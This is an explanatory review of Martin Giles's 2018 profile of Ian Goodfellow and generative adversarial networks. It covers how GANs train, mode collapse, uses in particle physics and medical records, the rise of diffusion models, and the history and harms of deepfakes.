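# "The GANfather": Martin Giles's 2018 profile of Ian Goodfellow and generative adversarial networks

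## What does "The GANfather" report, and how does a GAN work?

Martin Giles's *The GANfather* (2018) is a magazine profile of Ian Goodfellow, the American computer scientist who invented the generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN trains one neural network to make realistic data, such as photographs, by using a second network to detect its fakes. MIT Technology Review published the profile on 21 February 2018 in its March/April issue. The magazine's annual list of ten breakthrough technologies, in the same issue, included GANs under the title "Duelling neural networks". The design magazine Dezeen reproduced the entry in *MIT Technology Review's 10 Breakthrough Technologies of 2018* (2018). The entry listed Google Brain, DeepMind and Nvidia as key players and included a warning about "digital fakery".

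The profile has three parts. The first recounts the invention of GANs and explains why researchers wanted machines that could create images as well as recognise them. "AI fight club" describes the contest between the two networks and forecasts uses in science and medicine. "Bad fellows" covers fake images and video, attacks on security software, and Goodfellow's work on making machine learning secure.

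Giles spent 25 years at The Economist, where he edited the finance and economics pages and later led the coverage of Silicon Valley, according to his biography at the Hoover Institution, the policy research centre where he now works. He then became a partner at a venture capital firm before joining MIT Technology Review as its San Francisco bureau chief. His staff page there, *Martin Giles*, lists his beat as the future of computing and the companies shaping it.

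### Networks that generate

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes on examples. The network produces an output, a formula scores it, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates the gradient, which shows which way to adjust each parameter slightly to improve the score. By 2014 this method had worked very well for recognition. Given enough labelled photographs, a network could learn to pick out a pedestrian about to cross a road.

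A generative model learns the pattern of a data set (its probability distribution) and produces new examples that fit it. This skill is narrower than the word "imagination" in the profile's subtitle might suggest. Giles points out that a GAN trained on dog photographs can produce a dog with a new pattern of spots, but not a new kind of animal. Another GAN put random letters into its pictures of cats because its training data included captioned cat memes, and it learned the captions as part of the pattern.

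Giles also mentions that the faces earlier models produced tended to be blurry or to lack ears. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, a written version of a conference lecture, used an example that explains both faults. A model must predict the next frame in a video of a turning head, and it is scored on the average squared error across the pixels. The head could be at any of many slightly different angles in the next frame. The prediction with the lowest expected error is the average of all these possible frames, in which the ears practically vanish and the eyes blur. A better score would reward the model for producing any one of the sharp frames, but nobody knew how to write a formula for whether an image looks like a real photograph.

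### The night in Montreal

In Giles's telling, Goodfellow had the idea for GANs one night in 2014 at Les 3 Brasseurs, a Montreal bar where he was celebrating with a fellow doctoral student who had just graduated. Some friends asked him for help with a program that would create photographs by itself. They planned a complex statistical analysis of the elements that make up a photo, but Goodfellow told them that it would take too much number-crunching to work. He thought of pitting two neural networks against each other instead. His friends were sceptical, but he went home, coded into the early hours, and tested the program, which worked the first time.

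Goodfellow gave a more technical account in November 2025 to Peter Bauman, editor in chief of the art publication Le Random. In Bauman (2025), *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, he explains that his friends wanted their generator to produce a batch of images. The program would then check whether the average brightness of the pixels was right, then the correlation between every pair of pixels, and then the product of every triplet. Pairs alone capture little of what makes a photo look real, and the friends hoped that triplets would capture more. Goodfellow argued that the triplets would need more memory than a graphics processor has. He spoke loosely of a million triplets in an image of a thousand pixels, but the true number is about 166 million, which strengthens his argument.

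Goodfellow suggested that instead of listing statistics by hand, they could have a second network learn which features to check, perhaps a thousand of them, from real and generated photos. His friends replied that training one network was hard enough without training another inside the loop. Goodfellow now calls this "a fair objection" and says it is much of the reason GANs are no longer the state of the art.

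The two versions differ over how long the work took. Goodfellow remembers staying up for only about an hour after he got home, and says the all-nighter came later, while he was writing the paper. He used code from an earlier paper on image recognition as the discriminator, then copied it and turned it upside down to make the generator. The only new code was a few lines to reverse the learning signal. He trained the pair on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and got recognisable digits within two minutes. He also stresses that he was lucky, because a network has dozens of settings and researchers often try many combinations before anything works, but the ones he reused from the earlier project happened to work.

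The interview took place eleven years later, so the exact hour deserves little weight. The reused code makes the short version plausible, but it also changes the story, because the quick result rested on earlier work. Goodfellow says that everyone involved had worked on neural networks and generative modelling for years. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) had eight authors, who finished in about two weeks, as he recalls. Their acknowledgements thank a colleague, Frédéric Bastien, for rushing out a software feature the project needed, and Les Trois Brasseurs "for stimulating our creativity". Ten years later the conference that had accepted the paper, now called NeurIPS, gave it a Test of Time award. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024) put its citations at more than 85,000.

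### How the two networks train

The generator turns random numbers into artificial data. The discriminator takes an example, real or artificial, and estimates the probability that it is real. The 2014 paper defines their contest in one formula:

min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real example, z is a list of random numbers, and G(z) is the image that the generator makes from them. D is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that its input is real. E stands for an average, over real examples in the first term and over random inputs in the second. Both terms are averages of logarithms of probabilities, so neither can exceed zero. The first term approaches zero when the discriminator rates real examples as real, and the second approaches zero when it rates fakes as fake. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator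 to lower it.

The updates alternate:

1. Draw a batch of random inputs and run them through the generator to produce fakes.
2. Draw an equal number of real examples, run both batches through the discriminator, and adjust the discriminator's parameters slightly in the direction that raises V.
3. Draw fresh random inputs, run them through the generator and then the discriminator, and adjust only the generator's parameters, in the direction that lowers V.
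4. Start again.

Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator once for each generator update, the option that required the least computation. Fully training the discriminator in every round would take too much computing time, and on a finite data set the discriminator would overfit, meaning it would learn quirks of the particular training examples.

Real images appear only in the second step, so the generator never receives one. Giles simplifies this when he writes that "Both networks are trained on the same data set". The generator learns about real images only through the discriminator, from a gradient that indicates how a small change to each fake would have raised its rating. For that reason, Goodfellow suggested in his tutorial that the discriminator can also be thought of as a teacher. He added that GANs resist overfitting because the generator cannot copy training examples directly.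 However, *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a weak discriminator can miss memorisation.

In practice, the formula gives the generator too weak a signal early in training. The fakes are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, so the second term barely changes when the generator does. The 2014 paper proposed training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. If the discriminator gives a fake a 1% chance of being real, the new objective's signal is 99 times as strong as the original's, measured at the discriminator's raw score, before its conversion into a probability.

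### The ideal outcome, with an example

Why should this contest end in realistic images? The 2014 proof starts by holding the generator fixed and asking for the best possible discriminator. Take any image x. Real data contain it with probability p_data, and the generator produces it with probability p_g. The discriminator's answer D for that image contributes p_data log D + p_g log(1 − D) to the value of the game, and a line of calculus shows that this sum is largest when

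D = p_data / (p_data + p_g)

Given an image x, the best discriminator outputs the fraction of copies of x that would be real in an even mixture of real and generated images.

Imagine a data set with only two kinds of image, cats and dogs, in equal numbers, and a generator that produces 90% cats and 10% dogs. Every individual picture is flawless, so only the proportions can give the generator away. For a cat, the best discriminator answers 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.36. For a dog it answers 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83. With natural logarithms, the value of the game is

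0.5 log 0.36 + 0.5 log 0.83 + 0.9 log 0.64 + 0.1 log 0.17 ≈ −1.18

The discriminator rates dogs higher, so the generator can lower the value by making more of them. When the generator produces an even split, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image and the value is log ½ + log ½ = −log 4, about −1.39.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that no generator can push the value below −log 4 against the best discriminator, and that only a generator that matches the data perfectly reaches this minimum. The amount by which the value exceeds the minimum is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero only when they are identical. For the generator that favours cats, the value is about 0.20 above the minimum, so the divergence is about 0.10. Lowering the value against an ideal discriminator therefore means reducing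 the difference between artificial and real data, although nobody has to write that difference down.

### What the first experiments measured

Goodfellow and his colleagues tested GANs on handwritten digits, the Toronto Face Database and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A GAN does not calculate how probable a given image is, so they needed an indirect score. They drew samples from the trained generator, placed a small bell curve around each, added the curves together, and calculated how probable real test images were under the resulting smooth distribution. Statisticians call this a Parzen window estimate, and higher scores are better.

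| Model | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 | 1909 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 | 2110 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 | 1890 |
| GAN | 225 | 2057 |

The GAN came first on digits, 11 points ahead of the next best model, and second on faces. The standard errors for the face scores are 26 for the GAN and 50 for the leader, so the 53-point gap between them could well be due to chance.

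The score itself is a larger problem. Goodfellow and his colleagues warned that it had fairly high variance and worked poorly on data with many dimensions, such as images, but they knew of no better method. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, then applied it to the real digits, which should have scored highest. The real digits scored 243, while a crude model based on k-means, which sorts data into clusters around average points, scored 313. Because the score ranked a crude model above real data, we can't learn much from a gap between 225 and 214. Theis and colleagues concluded that researchers should generally avoid the score.

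The paper also printed randomly drawn samples next to the most similar training images, as evidence that the network had not memorised its data. Theis and colleagues found this check weak too, since shifting a picture by two pixels can change which training image counts as its nearest match. Goodfellow and his co-authors wrote that they "make no claim that these samples are better" than those of existing methods, only that they were at least competitive. In 2014, the GAN was a promising idea with a neat theory but little evidence that it outperformed its rivals. Goodfellow dates its take-off to November 2015, when a version called DCGAN appeared.

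### Why the proof does not guarantee success

The proof that training converges assumes that the networks can represent any distribution, that the discriminator reaches its best answer before every generator update, and that updates act directly on the generator's distribution. Real training adjusts the parameters of finite networks a little at a time, so the proof no longer applies. Goodfellow and his coauthors acknowledged this and pointed to the good record of neural networks in practice.

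A toy game in Goodfellow's tutorial shows how GAN training can fail to settle. One player controls a number x and tries to make the product xy small, while the other controls y and tries to make it large. The game has an equilibrium where both numbers are zero, but if each player keeps making tiny improvements to their own position, the pair circles that point forever. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found a simple GAN that also may not converge in the realistic case where the data occupy only a thin slice of the space of possible images. They also showed that certain penalties on the discriminator restore convergence, at least when training starts close enough to the solution.

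The best-known failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. The textbook-style survey *Generative Models* (2026) gives the extreme example of a GAN trained on all ten digits that produces only 8s. Goodfellow writes in his tutorial that total collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. In a partial collapse, the generator might produce many images with the same colours or several views of the same dog.

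The cats and dogs from the worked example show how this can happen. If the discriminator is frozen at 0.36 for cats and 0.83 for dogs, the generator does best by making only dogs rather than an even split. Once the discriminator adjusts, its best answers are 0.33 for dogs and 1 for cats, and the generator then does best by making only cats. The ideal solution requires the generator to account for how the discriminator will respond, but ordinary training improves it against the current discriminator. Goodfellow thought this difference might cause collapse, and he showed a simple experiment in which a GAN cycled from one kind of output to the next as the discriminator learned to reject each one.

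The profile covers these troubles only briefly. It quotes the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos, who calls GANs temperamental, and Giles attributes oddities such as two-headed animals to the difficulty of calibrating the two networks. In his tutorial, Goodfellow had instead listed malformed animals under problems with counting and overall structure, which he expected better network designs to fix. He also doubted that the two networks needed balancing at all.

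*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) introduced a test for measuring how severe mode collapse is. Researchers train a GAN on images that each stack three handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, giving 1,000 possible combinations. They then draw a large number of samples and count how many combinations appear at least once. When *VEEGAN* (2017) applied the test, a standard DCGAN produced 99 of the 1,000, and the paper's own method, designed to reduce collapse, produced 150.

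Results have improved a great deal since then. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trace collapse to the way the classic formula rates real and fake images separately. The generator can then do well by moving all its fakes just past a single dividing line, however alike they are. They instead used a formula, proposed by earlier researchers, that compares each fake with a real image, and added penalties that keep the discriminator's ratings from changing too sharply around both real and fake images. With the same penalties, the classic formula covered 693 combinations and the paired one covered all 1,000. When they applied the penalty to real images alone, training broke down under either formula. Theory guarantees convergence in that case too, but only once training is already near the solution.

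A perfect score on stacked digits does not show that a GAN will avoid mode collapse on photographs. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes mode collapse as the central concern with adversarial training. Counting combinations also misses a subtler fault, in which a generator covers every category but shows too little variety within each. For example, a GAN might write all ten digits but make every 7 nearly identical. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) distinguishes this fault from the loss of whole categories.

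## Did GANs supply the useful artificial data the profile promised?

### Particle physics

The most specific forecast in Giles's profile concerns a GAN that researchers at Yale and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had built to replace a slow simulation. The simulation models a calorimeter, the part of a particle detector that stops particles and measures their energy. A particle that hits the calorimeter's dense material sets off a shower of secondary particles, and the standard program, Geant4, follows each of them through the detector. *CaloGAN* (Paganini, de Oliveira and Nachman, 2017) reports that full simulation took up 50–70% of the computing resources of the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider.

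Their GAN produces only the end result, without simulating the cascade. The generator takes random numbers and the energy of the incoming particle and outputs the energy left in each of 504 detector cells, arranged in three layers. The physicists trained separate GANs for positrons, photons and charged pions, each on 100,000 Geant4 showers. They also had the discriminator add up the energy in every shower and compare it with the energy requested. This makes the generator less likely to produce showers with more energy than the incoming particle had, but does not rule them out.

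| Simulator | Processor | Showers per batch | Milliseconds per shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geant4 | Conventional | – | 1,772 |
| CaloGAN | Conventional | 1 | 13.1 |
| CaloGAN | Conventional | 1,024 | 2.03 |
| CaloGAN | Graphics | 1 | 14.5 |
| CaloGAN | Graphics | 1,024 | 0.012 |

The largest speed-up, nearly 150,000-fold, compares Geant4 on a conventional processor with a GAN that makes 1,024 showers at once on a graphics processor. When the GAN made one shower at a time, it was 120 to 135 times as fast as Geant4 on either kind of hardware.

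Giles called the GAN's predictions "pretty accurate", which was fair for the overall shape of the showers but not for finer differences. Paganini and colleagues tested those finer differences by training classifiers to tell particles apart by their showers. Positrons and photons leave very similar showers, so a classifier trained on Geant4 data identified only 66.1% of Geant4 showers correctly. A classifier trained on GAN showers scored 54.3% on the same task, little better than guessing, but 100% on other GAN showers. The GANs' positrons and photons therefore differed in some way that Geant4's did not. The physicists suspected that the GANs had added unphysical features and missed some of the real variety. Positrons and pions are much easier to distinguish, and the classifier trained on GAN showers scored 98.2% on them, against 99.6% for the one trained on Geant4.

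ATLAS, one of the two general-purpose experiments at the collider, did put GANs into production, with its own tool, FastCaloGAN. *AtlFast3* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2021) describes a simulator that combines FastCaloGAN with a conventional tool based on fitted formulas. At first the GANs handled only medium-energy hadrons (particles such as pions and protons), because they better reproduced how the depth and width of a shower vary together. The GANs improved accuracy but not speed. The new simulator needed as much computing time as its predecessor, which had no GANs and had already produced about 32 billion of the 52 billion simulated events for the 2015–2018 data.

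A 100,000-fold speed-up in the laboratory shrinks so much in practice because showers are only part of the simulation. They account for about 80% of the simulation time for a typical sample, according to *AtlFast3*, so even if a GAN produced them instantly, the remaining 20% would limit the overall gain to a factor of five. ATLAS came close to that limit. *Software and computing for Run 3 of the ATLAS experiment* (2024) reports that the fast simulator needs 20% of the processing time of the full one, and most of that goes on other parts of the detector. By then ATLAS was using GANs for more of the simulation, including low-energy photons and electrons, higher-energy pions and nearly all protons and neutrons. About half of all simulated events for the data-taking period that began in 2022 came from fast simulation, and most of the quantities that physicists analyse agreed with Geant4 to within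 a few per cent.

ATLAS was also testing possible successors to its GANs, perhaps because other kinds of model can produce more faithful showers. *CaloChallenge 2022* (Krause, Faucci Giannelli and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 models from a public competition on four sets of showers, with between 368 and 40,500 cells per shower. The GANs were small and fast, but their showers were less faithful. Diffusion models, which remove noise from an image in many small steps, and the related flow-matching models had the highest quality but were slow. Normalizing flows, which turn random numbers into data through reversible steps, offered the best compromise, although they became unwieldy as the number of cells increased.

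On the most detailed showers, the stronger of two classifiers could tell nearly every model's output from Geant4's almost without error. The exceptions were a diffusion model, a flow-matching model and a normalizing flow. But Krause and colleagues advise experiments against simply adopting the winner. ATLAS has a fairly coarse calorimeter and runs about 100 models side by side, so a small, fast model with some flaws in its shower shapes may suit it better than a large, precise one.

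### Medical records

Giles also reported that Casey Greene, then at the University of Pennsylvania, thought GANs could generate patient records almost as good as real ones. Researchers could share the artificial records widely while the originals stayed protected. But a generator can reproduce details of the people whose records it was trained on, and an attacker may also be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* (Ching, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that two earlier projects to generate medical records with GANs had taken no steps against such attacks.

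Greene's group addressed this with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person. Imagine running the same training twice, once with a certain patient's record and once without it. For any set of possible results S, differential privacy requires that

P(S with the patient) ≤ e^ε × P(S without the patient) + δ

and that the same holds with the two cases swapped. A small ε means that the patient's presence makes little difference, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. The price of a smaller ε is more noise in the data, as *Harnessing the power of synthetic data in healthcare* explains.

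*Privacy-Preserving Generative Deep Neural Networks Support Clinical Data Sharing* (Beaulieu-Jones, Wu and colleagues, 2019) applied this to SPRINT, a trial that compared intensive and standard treatment of high blood pressure. It used data from 6,502 participants, 6,000 of them for training. Each record contained the patient's systolic and diastolic blood pressure and number of medications at 12 time points. Since only the discriminator receives real data, the researchers capped how far any one patient could shift its parameters in an update and then added random noise. The guarantee therefore extends to every record the generator produces.

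The researchers reached ε = 3.5 with δ below 1 in 100,000. Choosing the best versions of the generator weakened the privacy guarantee slightly, bringing the total ε to 4. These limits are loose. At ε = 3.5, one patient's participation could in principle make some results about 33 times as likely (e^3.5 ≈ 33). That is the worst case, not an estimate of the actual leak. The researchers note that their total ε was on par with or lower than in other work on deep learning with differential privacy.

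The artificial patients resembled the real ones in several ways:

- **Correlations.** The researchers calculated how strongly each pair of measurements was related in the real data and again in the artificial data. The two sets of correlations matched at 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. Without the privacy protection, the figure was 0.96.
- **Treatment decisions.** When a patient's blood pressure was above target, doctors added a medication about 15% of the time in both sets of records.
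- **Expert judgement.** Three clinicians rated 50 real and 50 artificial patients each for realism on a ten-point scale. The averages were 5.26 for the real patients and 5.18 for the artificial ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The group also trained classifiers on artificial patients to predict which treatment a real patient had received. They expected the added noise to reduce accuracy somewhat. In a second test, on intensive-care records, models trained on artificial patients predicted heart failure about as well as models trained on real ones.

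Still, these results fall well short of Giles's example, in which researchers use artificial records to find out why a drug didn't work. The SPRINT records had only three measurements per visit, and they left out heart attacks and strokes, the kind of outcome the trial was designed to study. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues intended researchers to explore the artificial data first and then confirm any finding on the real records. They also warned that the method needs large samples, which could rule out small trials, and that it was not meant for whole genomes.

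Later tests were less encouraging. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, found that artificial data from a range of generative models either failed to stop privacy attacks or lost much of their usefulness. The data offered no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than older methods of anonymisation, and it was harder to predict which patterns would survive. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues had also cautioned that a theoretical privacy guarantee depends on correct software. Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2025), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, examined six public versions of PATE-GAN, another GAN with differential privacy. All six leaked more information than they were supposed to, and none matched the usefulness reported in the original paper.

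Researchers continue to use the approach. *Federated Spiking GANs with Rényi Differential Privacy for privacy-preserving synthetic EEG generation* applies the same capped, noisy updates to recordings of brain activity. It also notes that comparing such systems by noise level can be misleading, because two models trained with the same level of noise can have different values of ε if one trains for longer. Artificial records can be useful for exploring a data set or testing software, but a hospital can't assume they are safe to publish just because the patients are fictional.

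### Learning without labels

The profile's broadest promise was that GANs would make machines less dependent on people to label their training data. Giles suggested that a self-driving car could learn about many road conditions "without leaving the garage". The simplest approach would be to train a GAN on a small data set, generate more examples, and train a classifier on the enlarged set.

In *Ian Goodfellow*, a 2019 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Goodfellow said he had never heard of this particular approach working. The GAN and the classifier would learn from the same examples, and he knew of no reason why the GAN should generalise from them any better, though it might generalise differently. He suggested training many generative models on the same data and pooling their output, since each might pick up a different kind of variation, but he had not tried it.

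Goodfellow did cite a success in which the useful product was the discriminator rather than the artificial data. His colleague Tim Salimans had turned the discriminator into a classifier that decides which digit an image shows as well as whether the image is real. The fakes helped train this classifier. With only 100 labelled digits, its error rate fell below 1%, which until about 2014 had required around 60,000 labels, though it still needed many unlabelled images.

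Machines did come to learn from raw data, but mainly through self-supervised learning rather than GANs. In this method, a program hides part of a text or image and trains a network to fill it in, using the hidden part as the correct answer. Large language models do most of their learning by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text. They are also generative models, so Giles was right to expect a great deal from machines that learn to generate, even though their success did not depend on the adversarial contest. Goodfellow told Bauman in 2025 that almost everything powerful the industry had built for several years contained a generative model, and that this had surprised him a little.

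### Do a few hundred images suffice?

Giles wrote that GANs "can become proficient with a few hundred" training images, while other methods need tens of thousands. His own example doesn't support this, since Nvidia trained its generator of imaginary celebrities on 30,000 high-resolution photographs. The GANs described above used 100,000 showers per particle in physics and data from 6,000 patients in medicine. In the 2019 interview, Goodfellow said that one of deep learning's biggest limitations is that it needs a lot of data, and that methods that need fewer labels still require many unlabelled examples.

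The discriminator overfits so badly on small data sets that its ratings no longer help the generator improve. Karras, Aittala and colleagues reduced this problem in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020) by randomly altering both real and fake images, for instance by rotating or recolouring them, before showing them to the discriminator. They got good results with a few thousand images. That year, Zhao, Liu and colleagues used a similar method in *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* to produce convincing pictures from only 100 images, though of narrow subjects such as a single person's face. Giles's claim was therefore wrong as a general statement in 2018, and later work made it true only for some narrow subjects.

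### Imagination, creativity and consciousness

Giles also predicted that future historians would probably see GANs as "a big step toward creating machines with a human-like consciousness". His only argument is that imagining different scenarios is part of what makes us human. The two researchers he quotes next, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, praise GANs as a technical advance and don't mention consciousness.

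Goodfellow was far more cautious when the subject came up on the Lex Fridman Podcast a year later. He distinguished self-awareness, which a computer scientist can work with, from subjective experience, which he couldn't think of a way to test experimentally in people or machines. He saw a limited kind of self-awareness in some existing systems, but his example was reinforcement learning. Unlike a GAN that generates pictures, a reinforcement learning program learns by acting and has to model its own effect on its surroundings.

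Goodfellow told Bauman that GANs have "imagination but not creativity". He defines imagination as conjuring up a sensory experience that does not come from the senses, and he doesn't consider GANs creative because their training discourages anything unlike the examples. Artists have made original work with GANs, but he credits the artist, just as we wouldn't call paint creative for producing an interesting effect. He is less sure that creativity is missing from newer image generators that also learn from people's ratings. Those systems can move away from their training data towards what viewers enjoy, which he compares to an artist learning from a teacher.

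### Why diffusion models took over

In 2019, Goodfellow could still say that many of the best generated images came from GANs. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) then reported better results from diffusion models on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. The paper used a standard score that measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. At 256 by 256 pixels, the diffusion model scored 4.59, against 6.95 for BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN. The diffusion model also covered more of the variety in the real photographs.

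To train a diffusion model, researchers add a known amount of random noise to a real image and have a network predict that noise. They score the network by the squared error of its prediction. No opposing network can disrupt the training as it improves, and the model isn't rewarded for producing only the few kinds of image that fool a discriminator. Diffusion therefore avoids the difficulty that Goodfellow's friends raised in the bar.

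Diffusion images are sharp even though the models are trained with squared error, which blurred the turning head in Goodfellow's example of video prediction. When the model starts from pure noise, its best prediction of the finished image is a blurry average of many possibilities. However, the program moves only a small step towards that prediction before the network makes another. Each step rules out some of the possible images, so later predictions average over fewer of them and become sharper.

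All these steps make diffusion models slow. Adversarial training remains useful because a GAN needs only one pass through its generator. The GAN that Huang and colleagues built around a paired formula compared favourably with diffusion models on several standard image collections, though the images in those tests were at most 256 pixels across.

More often, a discriminator is now one component of a larger system, as Goodfellow noted in 2025. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, works on compressed images, and its developers used a discriminator to train the network that compresses and restores them. Others use a discriminator to speed up a finished diffusion model. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (Lin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a video model that originally needed many steps. After further training against a discriminator, it could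 generate two seconds of high-definition video in a single step.

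## Did the harm the profile feared from fake images and video arrive?

In "Bad fellows", the last part of the profile, Giles turns from useful artificial data to malicious fakes. He calls a machine that makes them "a perfect weapon for purveyors of fake news" who want to move share prices or sway elections. He notes that people were already using AI to put other people's faces on porn stars' bodies and words in politicians' mouths, and writes that GANs "didn't create this problem, but they'll make it worse". He also reports researchers' concern that attackers could use GANs to get malicious code past security software.

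Giles predicted that the harm from fake images and video would grow and that GANs would be a cause. Harm from fraud and fake sexual images has grown, but the effect on elections is much harder to establish. GANs played a smaller part than he expected.

### Where the word "deepfake" came from

Giles never uses the word "deepfake", although it was already in the news when the profile appeared on 21 February 2018. The trend began with an anonymous user who called himself "deepfakes", a play on deep learning and fakes. Timothy Anderson, of Stanford's electrical engineering department, dates the Reddit forum for deepfake videos to 2 November 2017. Its members posted pornography in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of female celebrities. *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here* (Cole, 2017), published on 11 December in Motherboard, VICE's technology publication, brought the user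 to wider attention.

A program called FakeApp then made the technique much easier to use. DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018) dates its release to early January 2018, while VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* (2018) dates it to the middle of the month. By 8 February Reddit had closed the forum under its policy against "involuntary pornography". Twitter, Discord and other sites had already acted against the videos. Giles's remark about pornography therefore described something already widespread enough for several companies to ban it.

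### How the first face swaps worked

The first deepfakes did not depend on GANs. *Deepfake Detection using Biological Features* (2023), a technical survey, calls FakeApp the first attempt to build a deepfake and describes it as a pair of autoencoders. *Celeb-DF* (2019), which introduced a collection of fake videos for research, calls the same basic method the "tool of choice" for making deepfakes in large numbers.

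An autoencoder is a neural network with two parts. The encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. Training adjusts both parts to make the rebuilt picture as close as possible to the original.

To swap two people's faces, the program uses one encoder for both people and a separate decoder for each. The encoder learns to record what varies from picture to picture, such as expression and head angle. Each decoder learns what one person looks like. When the program encodes a frame of the first person and runs the result through the second person's decoder, it produces the second person's face with the first person's expression.

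An autoencoder differs from a GAN mainly in how it is scored. It rebuilds a picture that already exists, so a simple formula can compare the result with the original. A GAN's generator has no original to match, so it needs a discriminator. The autoencoder also avoids much of the blurring in Goodfellow's example of the turning head, because the existing frame supplies the head's position.

Developers did combine GANs with autoencoders. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) describes FaceSwap-GAN, an improved version of an autoencoder program, which researchers used to build a data set. But the fake videos that the study traced to particular tools came from four other programs, including FakeApp and DeepFaceLab. It was unclear whether anyone had used the more advanced methods from research papers to make the videos circulating online.

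Videos of politicians saying things they never said did not require GANs either. In a well-known 2017 project, researchers at the University of Washington used a recurrent neural network (one that processes a sequence step by step) and more conventional video editing to match Barack Obama's mouth to recordings of his voice.

GANs nevertheless became the standard explanation for deepfakes. In December 2018, MIT Technology Review's *Inside the world of AI that forges beautiful art and terrifying deepfakes* attributed deepfakes as a whole to GANs. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) still says that GANs originally popularised them. Giles's statement that GANs had not created the problem was more accurate.

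### What GANs contributed

GANs did change one kind of fake, the portrait of a person who doesn't exist. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) counts invented faces among the most mature uses of GANs and describes Nvidia's StyleGAN series as a standard benchmark for them. These portraits are useful to people running fake accounts because a search for the picture won't lead to a real person they stole it from.

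Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) estimated that these accounts made up between 0.021% and 0.044% of active Twitter accounts, or about 10,000 accounts a day. They looked for profile pictures with the eyes in the position typical of StyleGAN faces, then inspected the candidates visually. The estimate is a lower bound because this method would miss portraits that someone had cropped differently or made with another kind of model. It also doesn't measure how many people the accounts deceived.

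GANs also proved useful for altering real faces. In a technique called GAN inversion, software finds the numbers that would make a generator reproduce a given photograph, then changes them to alter, for example, the person's age or expression. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) describes face editing as the most mature area of deepfakes and GAN inversion as crucial to it.

By then, diffusion models were overtaking GANs in animating faces too, according to *Zero-Shot Visual Deepfake Detection* (2025). They also made it easy to create a picture from a written description, without collecting photographs and training a network. It is hard to know which methods make most fakes, partly because commercial services often don't disclose how they work. General-purpose image and video generators, many of them built on diffusion, are the most likely main source in 2025 and 2026.

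### Other forecasts from the time

Others shared Giles's concern. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), published in the same month as the profile, was a much broader assessment. Its 26 authors came from universities, research institutes, companies and campaign groups, and the work grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier. They considered technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years.

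*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, printed a row of GAN faces from 2014 to 2017 to show how fast artificial images were improving, and called the latest "nearly indistinguishable from photographs". Its main argument was that attacks would become cheaper if AI could do work that once took skilled people, so more attackers could attack more targets. The report predicted that criminals would impersonate people with artificial speech, a danger Giles had not mentioned, and that AI would make propaganda and manipulated video a greater political threat, above all in authoritarian states. Its executive summary does not mention sexual images, although these were the most visible malicious use at the time.

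Giles returned to the subject in January 2019 with *Five Emerging Cyber-Threats To Worry About In 2019*, also for MIT Technology Review. This time he used the word "deepfakes" and put them first on his list. His scenarios were more specific than those in the profile. Criminals might use fake audio or video to back up the instructions in a fraudulent email, or move a company's share price by posting a fake video of its chief executive announcing a financial crisis. He repeated the warning about elections and added that fakes could stoke tension between countries. He wrote that making such fakes had once required a film studio but now took only a decent computer and a powerful graphics card.

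He no longer presented GANs as the source of the fakes and mentioned them only as a threat to security software. Researchers have since shown that attackers can fool machine-learning defences, but there is little public evidence that criminals have come to rely on GANs to do it.

### Sexual images

The harm is best documented for sexual images made without consent. Unlike false news, such an image can humiliate or frighten the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake.

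In 2019, the security company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. Knowable Magazine put the share at about 95% in 2020 and described most of the rest as jokes. These percentages show how people used the technology, but not how many people were harmed. A search of public websites also misses anything people make and share privately.

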